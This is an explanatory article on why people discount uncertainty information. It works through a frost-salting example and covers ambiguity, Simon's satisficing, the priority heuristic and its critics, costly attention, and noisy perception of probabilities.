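# Why people discount uncertainty information: satisficing, heuristics and the reading of probabilistic displays

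## What uncertainty information is and what it is worth

Uncertainty information is anything that shows how far an outcome may differ from the best estimate, such as a probability, an interval, a measure of spread or a stated degree of confidence. People who receive it often decide as if they had seen only the best estimate. Psychologists, economists and chart designers have studied this habit for decades but still disagree about its causes and how much harm it does.

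A car park manager has to decide this afternoon whether to spread salt, and the forecast low for tonight is 5 degrees Celsius. This is a *point estimate*, a single best-guess value, and water would not freeze at that temperature. If the forecasts she uses rarely miss by more than 2 degrees, she doesn't need to salt. If they quite often miss by 5 degrees, the decision is harder. She can't tell which is the case from the point estimate alone.

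Uncertainty information can take many forms. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) review practice across the sciences in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* and identify a scale of nine ways to express uncertainty about a fact or number, including a full probability distribution and a brief remark that some uncertainty exists. They call this direct uncertainty, as distinct from indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the evidence. A forecaster who gives "a 10% chance of frost" expresses direct uncertainty, and can express indirect uncertainty by adding that "we have few weather stations in this valley". A probability can express ignorance as well as chance. Someone who tosses a coin and covers it without looking should still give heads a probability of one half, though the coin has already landed.

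### The car park worked through

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, use the salting decision to show how to measure the value of uncertainty information. In their version, the forecast is 5 degrees every night, and the actual low follows a bell curve centred on 5. The curve's standard deviation, which measures how far outcomes typically fall from the centre, is 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees, each on a quarter of nights. A wider curve has more of its area below zero, so the chance of frost is 0.62%, 4.78%, 10.56% or 15.87% respectively.

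The scoring charges only for mistakes. Leaving the car park bare before a frost costs 100 points, and salting on a night without frost costs 10. To compare the two actions the manager needs their *expected value*: the average result, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Write p for the chance of frost. Not salting costs 100p on average, and salting costs 10(1 − p). The two are equal when 100p = 10 − 10p, which gives p = 10/110, or 1/11, about 9.1%. Above that threshold she should salt. (Wu and colleagues round it to 10%, which changes none of the four decisions.)

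| Standard deviation | Chance of frost | Average cost without salt | Average cost with salt | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees | 0.62% | 0.62 | 9.94 | No salt |
| 3 degrees | 4.78% | 4.78 | 9.52 | No salt |
| 4 degrees | 10.56% | 10.56 | 8.94 | Salt |
| 5 degrees | 15.87% | 15.87 | 8.41 | Salt |

An ideal decision-maker who never sees the spread but knows how often each of the four kinds of night occurs always puts the chance of frost at their average, 7.96%. That is below the threshold, so she never salts, and her expected score is −7.96. Wu and colleagues call this the *rational baseline*. An ideal decision-maker who does see the spread takes the better action in each row of the table, and her average score over the four rows is −5.69, the *rational benchmark*. The difference, 2.27 points a night, is the *value of information*. It can never be negative, because someone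 who has the information can always ignore it.

A display of the mean alone has no value here, because it shows 5 degrees every night and even a perfect reader of it stays at the baseline of −7.96. Seeing the spread matters on only half the nights. When the standard deviation is 2 or 3, the manager doesn't salt whether she has seen it or not. When it is 4, seeing it saves her 1.62 points, and when it is 5 it saves her 7.46, so more than four-fifths of the value comes from the nights with the widest spread. Someone who could foresee each frost would lose no points, a gain of 7.96 over the baseline, and knowing the spread provides a bit more than a quarter of that gain.

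### When the probabilities are themselves in doubt

Economists call the manager's situation *risk*: she does not know what will happen, but she knows the probabilities. The economist Frank Knight distinguished it in 1921 from uncertainty that nobody can measure, for instance because the event is unique or no record of similar events exists. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described the ground between the two and called it *ambiguity*. There a person has some information about the probabilities, but it is scanty, unreliable or conflicting, and she has little confidence in any one figure. (Other writers use the word differently; van der Bles and colleagues cite a scheme in which it means doubt about the outcomes.)

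Ellsberg's test case uses two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. One holds exactly 50 of each colour, and the other holds them in an unknown ratio. A person wins $100 for drawing the colour she bet on. Most of the people he asked had no preference between the colours in either urn, yet they would rather bet on red from the known urn than on red from the unknown one, and likewise for black. No set of probabilities fits those choices. The first preference implies that red has a chance below one half in the unknown urn, the second implies the same of black, and the two chances must add up to one. Ellsberg collected these answers informally, but he pointed to an almost identical experiment by the economist John Chipman that supported them. He also found that a number of thoughtful people kept to their choices after working through the inconsistency.

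The car park manager faces ambiguity if her only source is an app with no record of its past errors. Suppose she can say only that the chance of frost is between 0.62% and 15.87%. On a best guess of 7.96% she would not salt. Ellsberg's cautious decision-maker also considers the worst expectation that each action could reasonably have, which is a loss of 15.87 without salt and 9.94 with it. If she gives the worst case a weight of one fifth and her best guess the rest, she salts. Critics object that she is counting the bad cases twice, since her best guess already includes them. Decision theorists still disagree about this, so salting on a doubtful forecast is not good evidence of a mistake in either direction.

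### Discounting and its three forms

To *discount* uncertainty information is to give it less weight than the decision calls for, or no weight at all. (This is unrelated to discounting the future in economics.) People can discount uncertainty information in three ways.

The information may go *unsought*. The manager's app shows 5 degrees and displays the range only if she taps the screen, which she never does. She leaves the car park untreated every night and pays 7.96 on average, 2.27 more than she needed to.

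She may see the range but *misread* it. On a night with a standard deviation of 4, an interval that should contain the low 95 times in 100 runs from about −3 to 13 degrees. Suppose she takes −3 for tonight's low and 13 for tomorrow's high. She has read both numbers correctly, but she now believes frost is certain. She salts, which happens to be right. On a night with a standard deviation of 3, the interval runs from about −1 to 11, and the same misreading makes her salt when she should not. Over the four kinds of night she pays 6.87, so she still gets about half the value of the information by accident.

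Or she may understand the information but *underweight* it. She reads that the chance of frost is 10.56%, could explain the figure to a colleague, and decides that it will probably be fine. If she salts only on the nights when the forecast is most uncertain, she pays 6.09, not far from the ideal 5.69. If even a 15.87% chance does not persuade her, she never salts and pays 7.96.

The manager who never tapped loses exactly that amount. A researcher who has only people's choices may be unable to tell someone who never looked at the range from someone who looked and disregarded it. The researcher also needs to know whether she opened the range, what she thinks it means and how likely she thinks frost is. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, split the losses in a decision along similar lines. A person may start from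 a wrong idea of how common frost is (prior loss), fail to extract the information from the display (receiver loss), revise her beliefs wrongly once she has it (updating loss), or hold the right beliefs and pick the wrong action (optimisation loss). Misreading is a receiver loss. Underweighting can be an updating loss, if the 10.56% did not change her beliefs as it should have, or an optimisation loss, if she believed it but did not act on it. Their scheme starts from a person with the display in front of her, so it has no separate category for information she never looked for.

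Hullman and colleagues also hold that a choice can be called flawed only if the experimenter gave the person enough information to work out the best one. That information includes the possible outcomes, the payoffs, and either the probabilities or a way to derive them. The choice is then judged by its expected result, so someone who carried an umbrella because of a sound forecast did not err if the day stayed dry. Of the 39 studies they examined that drew conclusions about human shortcomings in AI-assisted decisions, only 10 met the condition in at least one version of the experiment. This low rate is a reason to check what participants could have known in any study of discounting.

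People can discount uncertainty information only if they receive it, which separates discounting from omission. In 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraqi weapons programmes. The Butler Review, the official inquiry that followed, found that the original intelligence assessments had expressed uncertainty that the public version dropped or did not make clear enough. Members of the public who came away certain had not discounted this uncertainty, because it never reached them.

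### When ignoring the spread is a mistake

A reader who skips available uncertainty information makes an error only if using it would have changed her choice by enough to matter, which depends largely on the stakes. Researchers have run the salting decision as a game with real players. In the version in *Understanding clinical and non-clinical decisions under uncertainty*, salt costs $1,000 a night whether or not it freezes, and a freeze on untreated roads costs $6,000, so the threshold for salting is a 1 in 6 (16.7%) chance of a freeze. The chance is below that on all four of the car park's nights, so with those stakes a manager who ignored the spread would choose correctly every time, and the value of the information would be zero.

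Higher stakes have the opposite effect. Suppose the manager lost 200 points, instead of 100, when frost formed on the bare car park. The threshold would drop to about 4.8%. Someone who knew only how often such nights freeze would salt every night and lose 9.20 points on average. The manager who takes 5 degrees at face value would never salt and would lose 15.92, more than the person with no forecast. An ideal reader of the spread would lose 7.03, so the manager loses an extra 8.89 points a night by treating the best guess as certain. *The Value of Knowing How Little You Know* (Morgan and Henrion, 2012) is the standard reference for this second measure, the expected value of including uncertainty. Its baseline is a person who treats the best guess as a fact, while the baseline for the value of information is a rational person who knows she is uncertain.

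Information is worth most to someone who is undecided between options. Kuwayama and Aldy (2022), in *Value of Science 203*, describe a classic example about a farmer with a crop worth $50,000. She can harvest it all today for $10,000, or over two days for $5,000 in total and risk losing the second half to rain. A perfect forecast for tomorrow is worth most to her, $3,888, when she puts the chance of rain at about 22%, because at that probability she has no reason to prefer either plan. The forecast's value falls as she grows surer of rain or of sunshine, and reaches zero once she is certain, even if she is wrong. This partly explains why people don't seek out uncertainty information. Someone who feels certain expects to gain nothing by looking, and because the calculation uses her own probabilities, it can't show that her confidence is misplaced.

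For some decisions, the spread doesn't affect the best choice, however high the stakes. Suppose the manager had to set a heating system for tonight's low and paid the square of the difference between her setting and the actual low. If she sets it for 5 degrees, she pays on average 4, 9, 16 or 25, the square of the night's standard deviation. Any other setting adds the square of its distance from 5, so 5 is the best setting every night, even though she pays more when the spread is wider. Herbert Simon in 1956 and Henri Theil in 1957 proved that the same holds for whole sequences of decisions if the costs are quadratic and the system responds linearly, a result economists call certainty equivalence. Hansen and Sargent (2004) point out in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"* that the decision-maker would prefer less uncertainty, but the amount of it doesn't change what she does.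 Salting is different because it is a yes-or-no choice with lopsided costs, so a small chance of a large loss can change the best choice.

Looking at a display also takes time and effort. Wu and colleagues imagine paying the participants in a salting experiment one dollar a round, plus or minus a cent for each point. An ideal participant who never looks at the display expects 92.0 cents, and one who reads it perfectly expects 94.3, about 2.5% more. They consider this a badly designed incentive. A participant who skips the chart gives up about two cents a round, and it is hard to call that a mistake.

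Research on discounting draws on two traditions. The first comes from Simon, who helped develop certainty equivalence but is better known for *bounded rationality*, the view that people choose with limited time, knowledge and computing power and so have good reason to settle for less than the ideal. The second is the *heuristics-and-biases* programme of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who from the early 1970s documented how rules of thumb lead people into predictable errors about probability. On Simon's view, a manager who sees 5 degrees and goes home may well be saving effort that she needs elsewhere. Kahneman and Tversky would suspect an error that she will repeat, including on the nights when she loses 7.46 points by it.

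## Satisficing and choice rules that skip probabilities

To maximise expected value, a person must list her options and everything each could lead to, then assign a value and a probability to every outcome. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, saw no evidence that people do this, or could do it, when a choice is at all complicated. He proposed some simplifications based on what he called "casual empiricism", and one of them uses no probabilities.

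### Acceptable whatever happens

Simon classifies outcomes as satisfactory or unsatisfactory instead of ranking them on a scale of values. The line between the two is the *aspiration level*, a term from psychology. The chooser works out which outcomes would satisfy her, then looks for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. If she examines the options one after another, she takes the first that meets this test. In 1956 Simon called this *satisficing*.

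Simon's satisficing rule sets V(s) to 1 if outcome s is satisfactory and 0 if it isn't. An option passes if V(s) = 1 for every s that could follow from it. The rule doesn't use probabilities, so an unsatisfactory outcome with a chance of 1 in 1,000 disqualifies an option just as one with an even chance would. Among the things a model of choice may need, Simon lists knowledge of which outcomes are possible separately from knowledge of how probable they are, and he calls the latter more precise.

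Suppose the car park manager accepts any loss up to 10 points. Salting never loses more than that, so it passes, while leaving the ground bare passes only if frost is impossible. A bell curve gives every low some probability, so she salts every night and loses 9.20 points on average, more than the 7.96 she would lose by never salting. She does better, losing 6.87 on average, if she treats the 95% interval as the full range of possible lows. With a standard deviation of 2, the interval runs from about 1 to 9 degrees and she leaves the ground bare. On the other nights it reaches below zero and she salts. A manager who mistakes the ends of the interval for the lows of two different nights also salts whenever the interval reaches below zero, so she makes the same choices and has the same average loss.

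Satisficing in this sense differs from acting on the best estimate. Someone who takes 5 degrees at face value reduces the possible outcomes to one and picks the best action for it. Simon calls this the "certainty rule" and groups it with the classical maximising methods he wanted to replace. His satisficer considers the range of outcomes but ignores their probabilities, which makes her too cautious in the car park.

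### Selling a house without probabilities

Simon's main example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers arrive in sequence, and he has to accept or refuse each before he sees the next. Simon argues that a yes-or-no payoff can describe this seller even though he would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, because he may never see the two offers side by side.

Simon derives the best acceptance price for each day in an appendix. It equals the amount the seller can expect if he refuses that day's offers and continues to choose well. Suppose that the best offer on each of three days is equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and that he must sell by the third day. He expects $15,000 on day three, so he should refuse anything lower on day two, which raises his expectation to $16,000. He should then refuse anything below $16,000 on day one, which raises it to $16,667.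 A seller who doesn't know the probabilities and holds out for $15,000 until the last day expects $16,333, while one who takes the first day's best offer expects $15,000. In this example, the fixed aspiration level achieves four-fifths of the full calculation's gain over taking the first offer.

The calculation requires almost complete knowledge of how likely each offer is on every later day, which Simon's ordinary seller doesn't have. He sets a high price, watches the offers, and moves the price up or down until he accepts one, "without ever making probability calculations". He learns about the spread of offers from experience, and it influences him without his putting a number on it.

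In Simon's model, a person's aspiration level rises when she finds satisfactory options easily and falls when she has trouble finding them. A persistent person may instead keep her standards and widen the search. Simon admitted that this account was vague, but it explains why a satisficer rarely ends up with nothing to choose.

Satisficing can greatly reduce the number of options a person has to examine. Simon estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. When he looked for a clearly won position instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100 sequences in each of the two positions he tried.

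In a footnote, he also described an informal test he had given to students and friends. One option in the problem would bring either a very large profit or ruin, depending on an event whose probability they could not compute. They disliked that option and kept trying to invent others that depended less on the event. Like the people who avoided Ellsberg's unknown urn, they had noticed the uncertainty and wanted to escape it.

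Simon's 1956 sequel examined the environment in which a simple rule has to work. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts the environment among the most important factors in Simon's theory. Simon modeled an animal that needs only food, which lies in scattered heaps. The animal wanders at random until it sees food a few moves ahead, then goes to it. Suppose one point in 10,000 holds food and each step brings 1,000 new points into view. The animal then has about a 9.5% chance of seeing food at each step. If it must see food within 97 steps or starve, it fails about once in 16,000 tries, even though it has no idea where food is likely to be. If food were ten times scarcer, the same rule would fail 38% of the time.

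### The priority heuristic

Fifty years later three psychologists applied aspiration levels to choices in which the experimenter states every probability. Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, proposed that people choosing between two gambles compare one feature at a time and stop at the first difference that is big enough. For gambles with two possible gains, the steps are:

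1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, take the gamble with the higher minimum.
2. Otherwise compare the probabilities of the minimum gains. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the lower probability of its minimum.
3. Otherwise take the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

In step 1 people round the tenth to a "prominent" number such as 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50. With more than two outcomes, the probability of the maximum gain is a fourth feature.

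In the 1970s, Kahneman and Tversky gave participants a choice between 2,400 for sure and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The minimum gains are 2,400 and 0, so they differ by 2,400. This is far above the rule's threshold of a tenth of the largest gain, which is 250, rounded to 200. A person using the rule therefore takes the sure 2,400 without using any probabilities, although the gamble is worth slightly more on average (2,409). She would make the same choice if the chance of getting nothing were one in a million.

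Removing a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options leaves a 34% chance of 2,400 against a 33% chance of 2,500. Both minimum gains are now zero, and the chances of getting nothing, 66% and 67%, are only a point apart, so she decides by the maximum gain and takes the 33% chance of 2,500. Most of Kahneman and Tversky's participants made both choices. No one who maximises expected utility (the average of how much each outcome is worth to her) can do so. If the utility of nothing is zero, preferring the sure 2,400 implies that 0.34 times the utility of 2,400 exceeds 0.33 times the utility of 2,500, and the second choice implies the opposite.

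Brandstätter and colleagues assume that people read all the numbers once, including the probabilities, before comparing any of them, and that the heuristic governs what they do next. It therefore describes how people underweight information they have read, in some cases giving it no weight, and doesn't cover information they never sought.

For losses, the rule first compares the smallest loss possible under each option. In the salting game with real players, where salt costs $1,000 and a freeze on untreated roads costs $6,000, the smallest loss is $1,000 with salt and nothing without it. That gap is more than a tenth of the largest loss, $6,000, so a player using the heuristic leaves the roads bare whether the chance of a freeze is 5% or 30%. This is the right choice at 5% but the wrong one at 30%, when bare roads cost $1,800 on average. Simon's satisficer also ignores the probability, but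 if she could accept a loss of $1,000, she would salt in both cases, which is right at 30% and wrong at 5%.

Brandstätter and colleagues tested the heuristic on 260 problems from four earlier studies, measuring how often it predicted the choice most participants had made. They mainly compared it with cumulative prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula, which has five adjustable parameters. The formula converts outcomes into subjective values and probabilities into weights, multiplies each value by its weight, and adds up the products.

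| Problems | Number | Priority heuristic | Prospect theory, tuned on other problems | Prospect theory, tuned on these problems | Information the heuristic leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gambles | 14 | 100% | 64% | not tested | 22% |
| Five-outcome lotteries | 90 | 87% | 73% | 87% | 78% |
| Gamble or sure sum | 56 | 89% | 79% | 91% | 31% |
| Randomly drawn gambles | 100 | 85% | 82% | 99% | 15% |
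| All | 260 | 87% | 77% | not tested | not given |

They also timed 121 students and found that choices took longer when the rule required three comparisons than when it required one. For two-outcome gambles, the median times were 10.1 and 9.3 seconds.

Brandstätter and colleagues found choices that the heuristic predicts wrongly. Offered a 74% chance of 88 or an 86% chance of 19, most people choose the 88, but the heuristic predicts they will choose the 19. In another set of 450 problems, the heuristic did best when the two expected values were close. It predicted less well than its rivals once one value was about twice the other, and where the gap was widest it was right only slightly more than half the time. Brandstätter and colleagues therefore restrict it to difficult choices, where the larger expected value is no more than about twice the smaller. The heuristic also predicts only the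 majority's choice, so it can match 87% of majorities without describing how any one person decides.

### Tests against it, and the replies

Critics soon produced problems on which the priority heuristic predicted choices poorly. Michael Birnbaum, a psychologist with a rival formula, showed that it failed to predict more than half of the majority choices in several of his earlier experiments. In their main reply, *Risky choice with heuristics* (2008), Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig argued that features of those problems had prompted people to use other rules. On their view, people have an "adaptive toolbox" of rules and use the priority heuristic only when no easier rule settles the choice.

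Birnbaum (2008), in *New tests of cumulative prospect theory and the priority heuristic*, then designed problems without the features that the reply had named, in which neither gamble's expected value was more than twice the other's. He gave them to 167 students, asked each question twice to estimate how often people choose by mistake, and let three students play one of their chosen gambles for money. The heuristic matched the majority in one of the eight main choices, with a majority of 52%. Prospect theory also failed in these choices.

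A second part of the experiment gives better evidence about probabilities. Students chose between a risky gamble that paid $100 or $5 and a safer one that paid $50 or $20, with the same chance of the higher prize in both. The minimum gains differ by $15, which is more than a tenth of $100, so anyone using the heuristic takes the safer gamble whatever that chance is. Birnbaum varied the chance of the higher prize. At 90%, an estimated 24% of students preferred the safer gamble, and at 10%, an estimated 87% did. Their choices therefore depended on a probability that the heuristic ignores here.

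Other studies reached similar conclusions. Glöckner and Betsch (2008), in *Do People Make Decisions Under Risk Based on Ignorance?*, ran three studies with problems chosen because the models predict different choices, and prospect theory often described the choices better. Fiedler (2010), in *How to study cognitive decision algorithms*, varied the three features independently and found no support for the heuristic. The latest test, *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* (Fisher, Larue and Schmidt, 2025), extended the heuristic to a task in which people say whether they would repeat a gamble after a win or a loss, must play it once, and then decide whether to play again. Many change their minds, but the extended heuristic predicted less risk-taking than the 100 participants showed.

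Other researchers recorded what people looked at. A person who weighs each prize by its probability should look back and forth between the two, while a person who compares the gambles' minimum prizes should look across gambles. Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen (2008), in *Process Models Deserve Process Data*, found that people often moved between prizes and their probabilities, which the heuristic does not account for.

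Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2008), in *Postscript*, conceded that this was the most important of the process tests but disputed its benchmark. They calculated that, with two-outcome gambles, someone who weighs prizes by probabilities makes four moves between a prize and its probability for every move across gambles, a ratio of 4, while someone who compares features has a ratio of 0.5. If half the participants use each strategy, the average ratio is 2.25, so a ratio of 2 is compatible with a majority who compare features. The calculation is sound, but it shows that the heuristic is hard to test. When the initial read-through is counted, the expected share of moves between a prize and its probability is 42% to 50% under the heuristic and 57% under weighing. Records of where people look can hardly distinguish predictions that close, and they can't show whether someone who read a probability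 then ignored it.

Birnbaum's broader complaint was that the toolbox can't be refuted, since its proponents can explain any failure by saying that people used another tool. Brandstätter and colleagues answered that each tool has a limited range and that a single formula with adjustable parameters is even harder to refute. They accepted that they still had to specify in advance which situation calls for which rule. Until someone does, the heuristic is best read as a good summary of some sets of majority choices and a poor account of how people generally treat stated probabilities. The change from 24% to 87% is hard to reconcile with any rule in which people stop after comparing the minimum gains.

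### When leaving information out predicts better

Gigerenzer's case for simple rules does not rest on the priority heuristic, since most of the evidence comes from inference tasks that have a right answer, such as judging which of two cities is larger. He calls a rule *ecologically rational* when it suits the environment where a person uses it, as random wandering suits Simon's animal while food is plentiful. One of his rules, Take The Best, checks clues from most to least reliable and decides on the first one that separates the cities. Such rules sometimes predict new cases as well as, or better than, methods that weigh every clue.

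The explanation is that a model can go wrong because it is too simple to fit the world, which statisticians call *bias*, or because its estimated parameters follow chance features of a small sample, which they call *variance*. A rule with nothing to estimate has no variance, so if its bias is small enough, it beats a richer model that has learned from too few cases. For example, prospect theory scored 99% on the randomly drawn gambles when tuned on those same problems, but averaged 82% when tuned on others.

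Suppose every night at the car park has a standard deviation of 3 degrees, so the true chance of frost is 4.78% and the manager should never salt. She doesn't know this and has records of ten similar nights. If they include at least one frost, she estimates the chance at 10% or more and salts. This happens with 39% of such records, so on average she pays 6.62 a night, while a colleague who ignores the records and never salts pays 4.78. But on nights with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the manager who uses the records pays about 9.7 and the colleague pays 15.87.

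If the manager has the correct figure, 4.78%, she has nothing left to estimate and no sampling error to avoid. Comparing the figure with her threshold gives her the right choice every time, so ignoring it can't improve her decision. In most experiments on discounting, the experimenter likewise states the correct probabilities. The remaining reason to skip them is to save effort, which economists treat as a cost of attention. The statistical argument for skipping them partly applies again outside the laboratory, where a reader may have good reason to think that a stated probability came from a small sample or a bad model.

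Brandstätter and colleagues point out that preferences between gambles, unlike inferences, have no outside criterion of accuracy, so nobody can check whether a person was correct to want the sure 2,400. They present the priority heuristic as a description of choices and do not claim that people choose better by using it.

### Stopping early and answering a different question

A person who satisfices searches until she finds an option that meets her standard, then stops. The heuristics that Kahneman and Tversky studied work differently. Many of them rely on what Kahneman later called *attribute substitution*, in which a person answers an easier question than the one she faces without noticing the swap. Asked how likely frost is tonight, she may instead judge how cold 5 degrees sounds. She has no standard that this answer must meet, and she may have thought about it for some time.

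A satisficer doesn't have to discount uncertainty information, because her standard can refer to a probability. Suppose the manager accepts bare ground when the chance of frost is below 10%. She reads one number and compares it with her limit, and on the four kinds of night she does as well as an ideal decision-maker.

Both traditions use the word "heuristic", which adds to the confusion. In *We favor formal models of heuristics rather than lists of loose dichotomies*, Marewski, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer were surprised that critics objected that heuristics can lead to biases, because researchers can calculate in advance how many errors a fully specified rule will make and then measure them. That is true of Take The Best, whose steps can be written down, but much less true of a substitution that a researcher infers from the error itself.

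Researchers who study charts sometimes treat satisficing and substitution as the same thing. Kale and co-authors (2020), studying how people compare two distributions, describe heuristics that substitute an easier question as "also commonly known as satisficing". But the two problems have different remedies. If a chart reader stopped early because the answer seemed good enough, higher stakes or a quicker way to read the spread should make her look further. If she judges the chance that one group beats another by the distance between their averages, paying her more may only make her measure that distance more carefully. She needs a display in which the easier question has the same answer as the right one.

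## Models in which attention is costly or perception is noisy

Simon's satisficer stops searching once an option is good enough, whether or not further searching would be worthwhile. Economists have since modeled people as looking at a piece of information only if it improves their decision enough to justify the effort. Other researchers assume that people perceive numbers imprecisely, much as they do brightness or weight, and compensate by leaning toward what they would have guessed anyway. Both accounts predict that people will discount uncertainty information, and in both, discounting can be the best use of limited mental capacity.

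### A price on attention

In Gabaix's *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality* (2014), a person builds a simplified picture of the world and then acts as if it were true. Thousands of facts, from her income to interest rates in Hungary, have some bearing on any decision, and she leaves most of them at a *default*, typically their average value. She gives each fact an attention weight m between 0 (ignored) and 1 (fully taken into account). If a fact differs from its default by x, she acts as if the difference were only mx.

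The manager's heating system, with its squared losses, shows how a person sets the weight. Suppose the forecast varies from night to night around its usual 5 degrees, with a standard deviation of σ. If she takes in only a share m of each change, she adds (1 − m)²σ² to her average loss. If attention adds a further k × m, the total is smallest when m = 1 − k/(2σ²), or when m = 0 if that is negative. With k = 8 and a standard deviation of 4 degrees, m is 0.75, and she treats a forecast of 9 degrees as 8. With a standard deviation of 2 degrees, m is 0, and she leaves the heating set for 5 without checking the forecast.

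Gabaix's general rule is to ignore any fact that would change the action by only a small amount. A person following the rule multiplies the fact's typical variation by how far a one-unit change in the fact would move the best action, and ignores the fact if the result is at or below a cutoff. The cutoff is √(k/curvature), where curvature measures how fast losses grow as the action moves away from the best one. Here k is 8 and the curvature is 2, so the cutoff is 2 degrees. The spread around tonight's forecast doesn't change the best heating setting, so a person who follows the rule ignores it for any positive k.

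Salting is a yes-or-no choice, so it suits a simpler model in which she either reads the spread at a fixed cost or doesn't read it. Reading it is worth 2.27 points a night, so if the cost is higher than that, she does best never to read it and never to salt. If a point is worth a cent and she values her time at $12 an hour, 2.27 points is worth just under seven seconds of her time.

Much of this effort may be needed only once, though. Suppose it takes her 100 points' worth of effort to learn that she should salt when the standard deviation is 4 or more, and almost none to check the figure after that. The gains make up for that effort in about 44 nights, so learning the rule makes sense for a manager who faces this decision all winter but not for someone who faces it once.

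Partial attention may also do her no harm. Suppose she perceives only a share m of the gap between tonight's chance of frost and the usual 7.96%. If m is above 0.44, she makes the right choice on all four kinds of night, because the chances she perceives stay on the correct side of her threshold. If m is between 0.14 and 0.44, she chooses wrongly only on nights with a standard deviation of 4, and she loses little by it.

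Economists have estimated such weights from behaviour. Gabaix cites one study in which shoppers responded to sales taxes as if m were 0.35, and another in which car buyers gave fuel prices a weight of 0.72. A different team that studied car buyers could not rule out full attention. These weights are hard to estimate because a weak response to a price can mean either that people didn't notice it or that they didn't mind it. *Bounded Attention and Attenuated Elasticities* (2026) puts Gabaix's rule into a standard model of consumer demand and has to assume a fixed default price to measure how much inattention weakens the response to price.

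The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply similar reasoning to thinking itself. They call a mental procedure *resource-rational* if, of all the procedures the person's mind can run, it gives the best results once time and effort are counted against it. Suppose the manager judges the chance of frost by imagining possible nights. Each additional night takes effort and is less likely than the last to change her choice, so she should stop after a few. But if she imagines five nights when the true chance of frost is 15.87%, she has a 42% chance of imagining no frost and leaving the ground bare. Her procedure might still be the best available to someone with little time, even though an outside observer would say that she neglected a known risk.

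Both versions have the difficulty that a person must know what looking is worth before she looks. The manager needs the four standard deviations, how often each occurs, and the payoffs to calculate the 2.27 points. Choosing which facts to examine can also be harder than the original decision, since 20 facts allow more than a million combinations. Gabaix avoids comparing combinations by giving each fact its own formula when the facts vary independently, and he suggests that the selection happens quickly and mostly outside awareness. His formula still depends on how much the person thinks a fact varies. A manager who wrongly believes that forecasts are about equally reliable every night ignores the spread, so she never discovers her mistake.

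### Probabilities seen through noise

A person may also read "95%" and form only an imprecise impression of how likely that is. The mathematics is easiest in *log odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 95% corresponds to odds of 19 and 50% to odds of 1. Log odds are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it.

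Let L be the log odds of the stated probability. The reader's impression is r = L + error, where the error averages zero and has variance ν². Before reading, she expects log odds somewhere around a default d, with variance σ². If both follow bell curves, her best estimate is an average of the impression and the default, each weighted by one over its variance:

estimate = w × r + (1 − w) × d, where w = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

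The errors cancel out over many readings, so the estimate averages wL + (1 − w)d. Statisticians call this pull toward d *shrinkage*. It improves accuracy because an unusually extreme impression is probably partly due to error.

If the noise is as variable as her expectations, w is 0.5. If her default is also even odds, d is zero and she halves the log odds, which means taking the square root of the odds. A stated 95% has odds of 19, whose square root is 4.36, so she treats it as about 81%. A stated 1% has odds of 1/99, whose square root is about 1/10, so she treats it as about 9%.

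The relation between stated and perceived probability is a straight line with slope w when both are plotted in log odds, so psychologists call it *linear in log odds*. On an ordinary probability scale it is a reversed-S curve, which lies above the true value for small probabilities and below it for large ones. The curve for decision weights in prospect theory has the same general shape. The shrinkage account offers a reason for this shape and implies that the curve should flatten as noise increases.

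In the car park, the result depends heavily on the default:

| Standard deviation | Stated chance of frost | Treated as, default 50% | Treated as, default 7.96% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees | 0.62% | 7.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 degrees | 4.78% | 18.3% | 6.2% |
| 4 degrees | 10.56% | 25.6% | 9.2% |
| 5 degrees | 15.87% | 30.3% | 11.3% |

With a default equal to the usual chance of frost, she makes the right choice every night, though when the standard deviation is 4 her estimate is only just above her 9.1% threshold. With a default of even odds, she also salts when the standard deviation is 3, which is a mistake. Shrinkage toward even odds therefore makes people too responsive to small risks and too doubtful of near-certainties. It can explain why they treat 5% and 15% as almost the same, but it can't explain why someone would take a forecast of 5 degrees as certain, because that would require a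 default close to "no frost".

Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford (2021) proposed one of the best-known models of this kind, in which noise in processing probabilities pulls a person's estimate toward an intermediate value she expected beforehand. They ran experiments on risk-taking and measured noise by the variability of people's choices, but the experiments did not test the model's predictions about probability weighting.

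### Asking people how sure they are of their own answers

Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, tested the idea more directly in several online experiments with more than 3,000 participants. In one, 500 people stated the sure amount they considered as good as a lottery that paid between $15 and $25 with a chance of 1% to 99%. They then said how certain they were that their true value for the lottery was within 50 cents of that amount. Another 500 saw coloured balls that a computer had drawn from one of two bags and estimated how likely it was that each bag had been used. They then said how certain they were that the best possible estimate was within a percentage point of their own. Enke and Graeber call a person's doubt about her own answer *cognitive uncertainty*. It is separate from the lottery's risk, which would remain even if she were sure what the lottery was worth to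 her.

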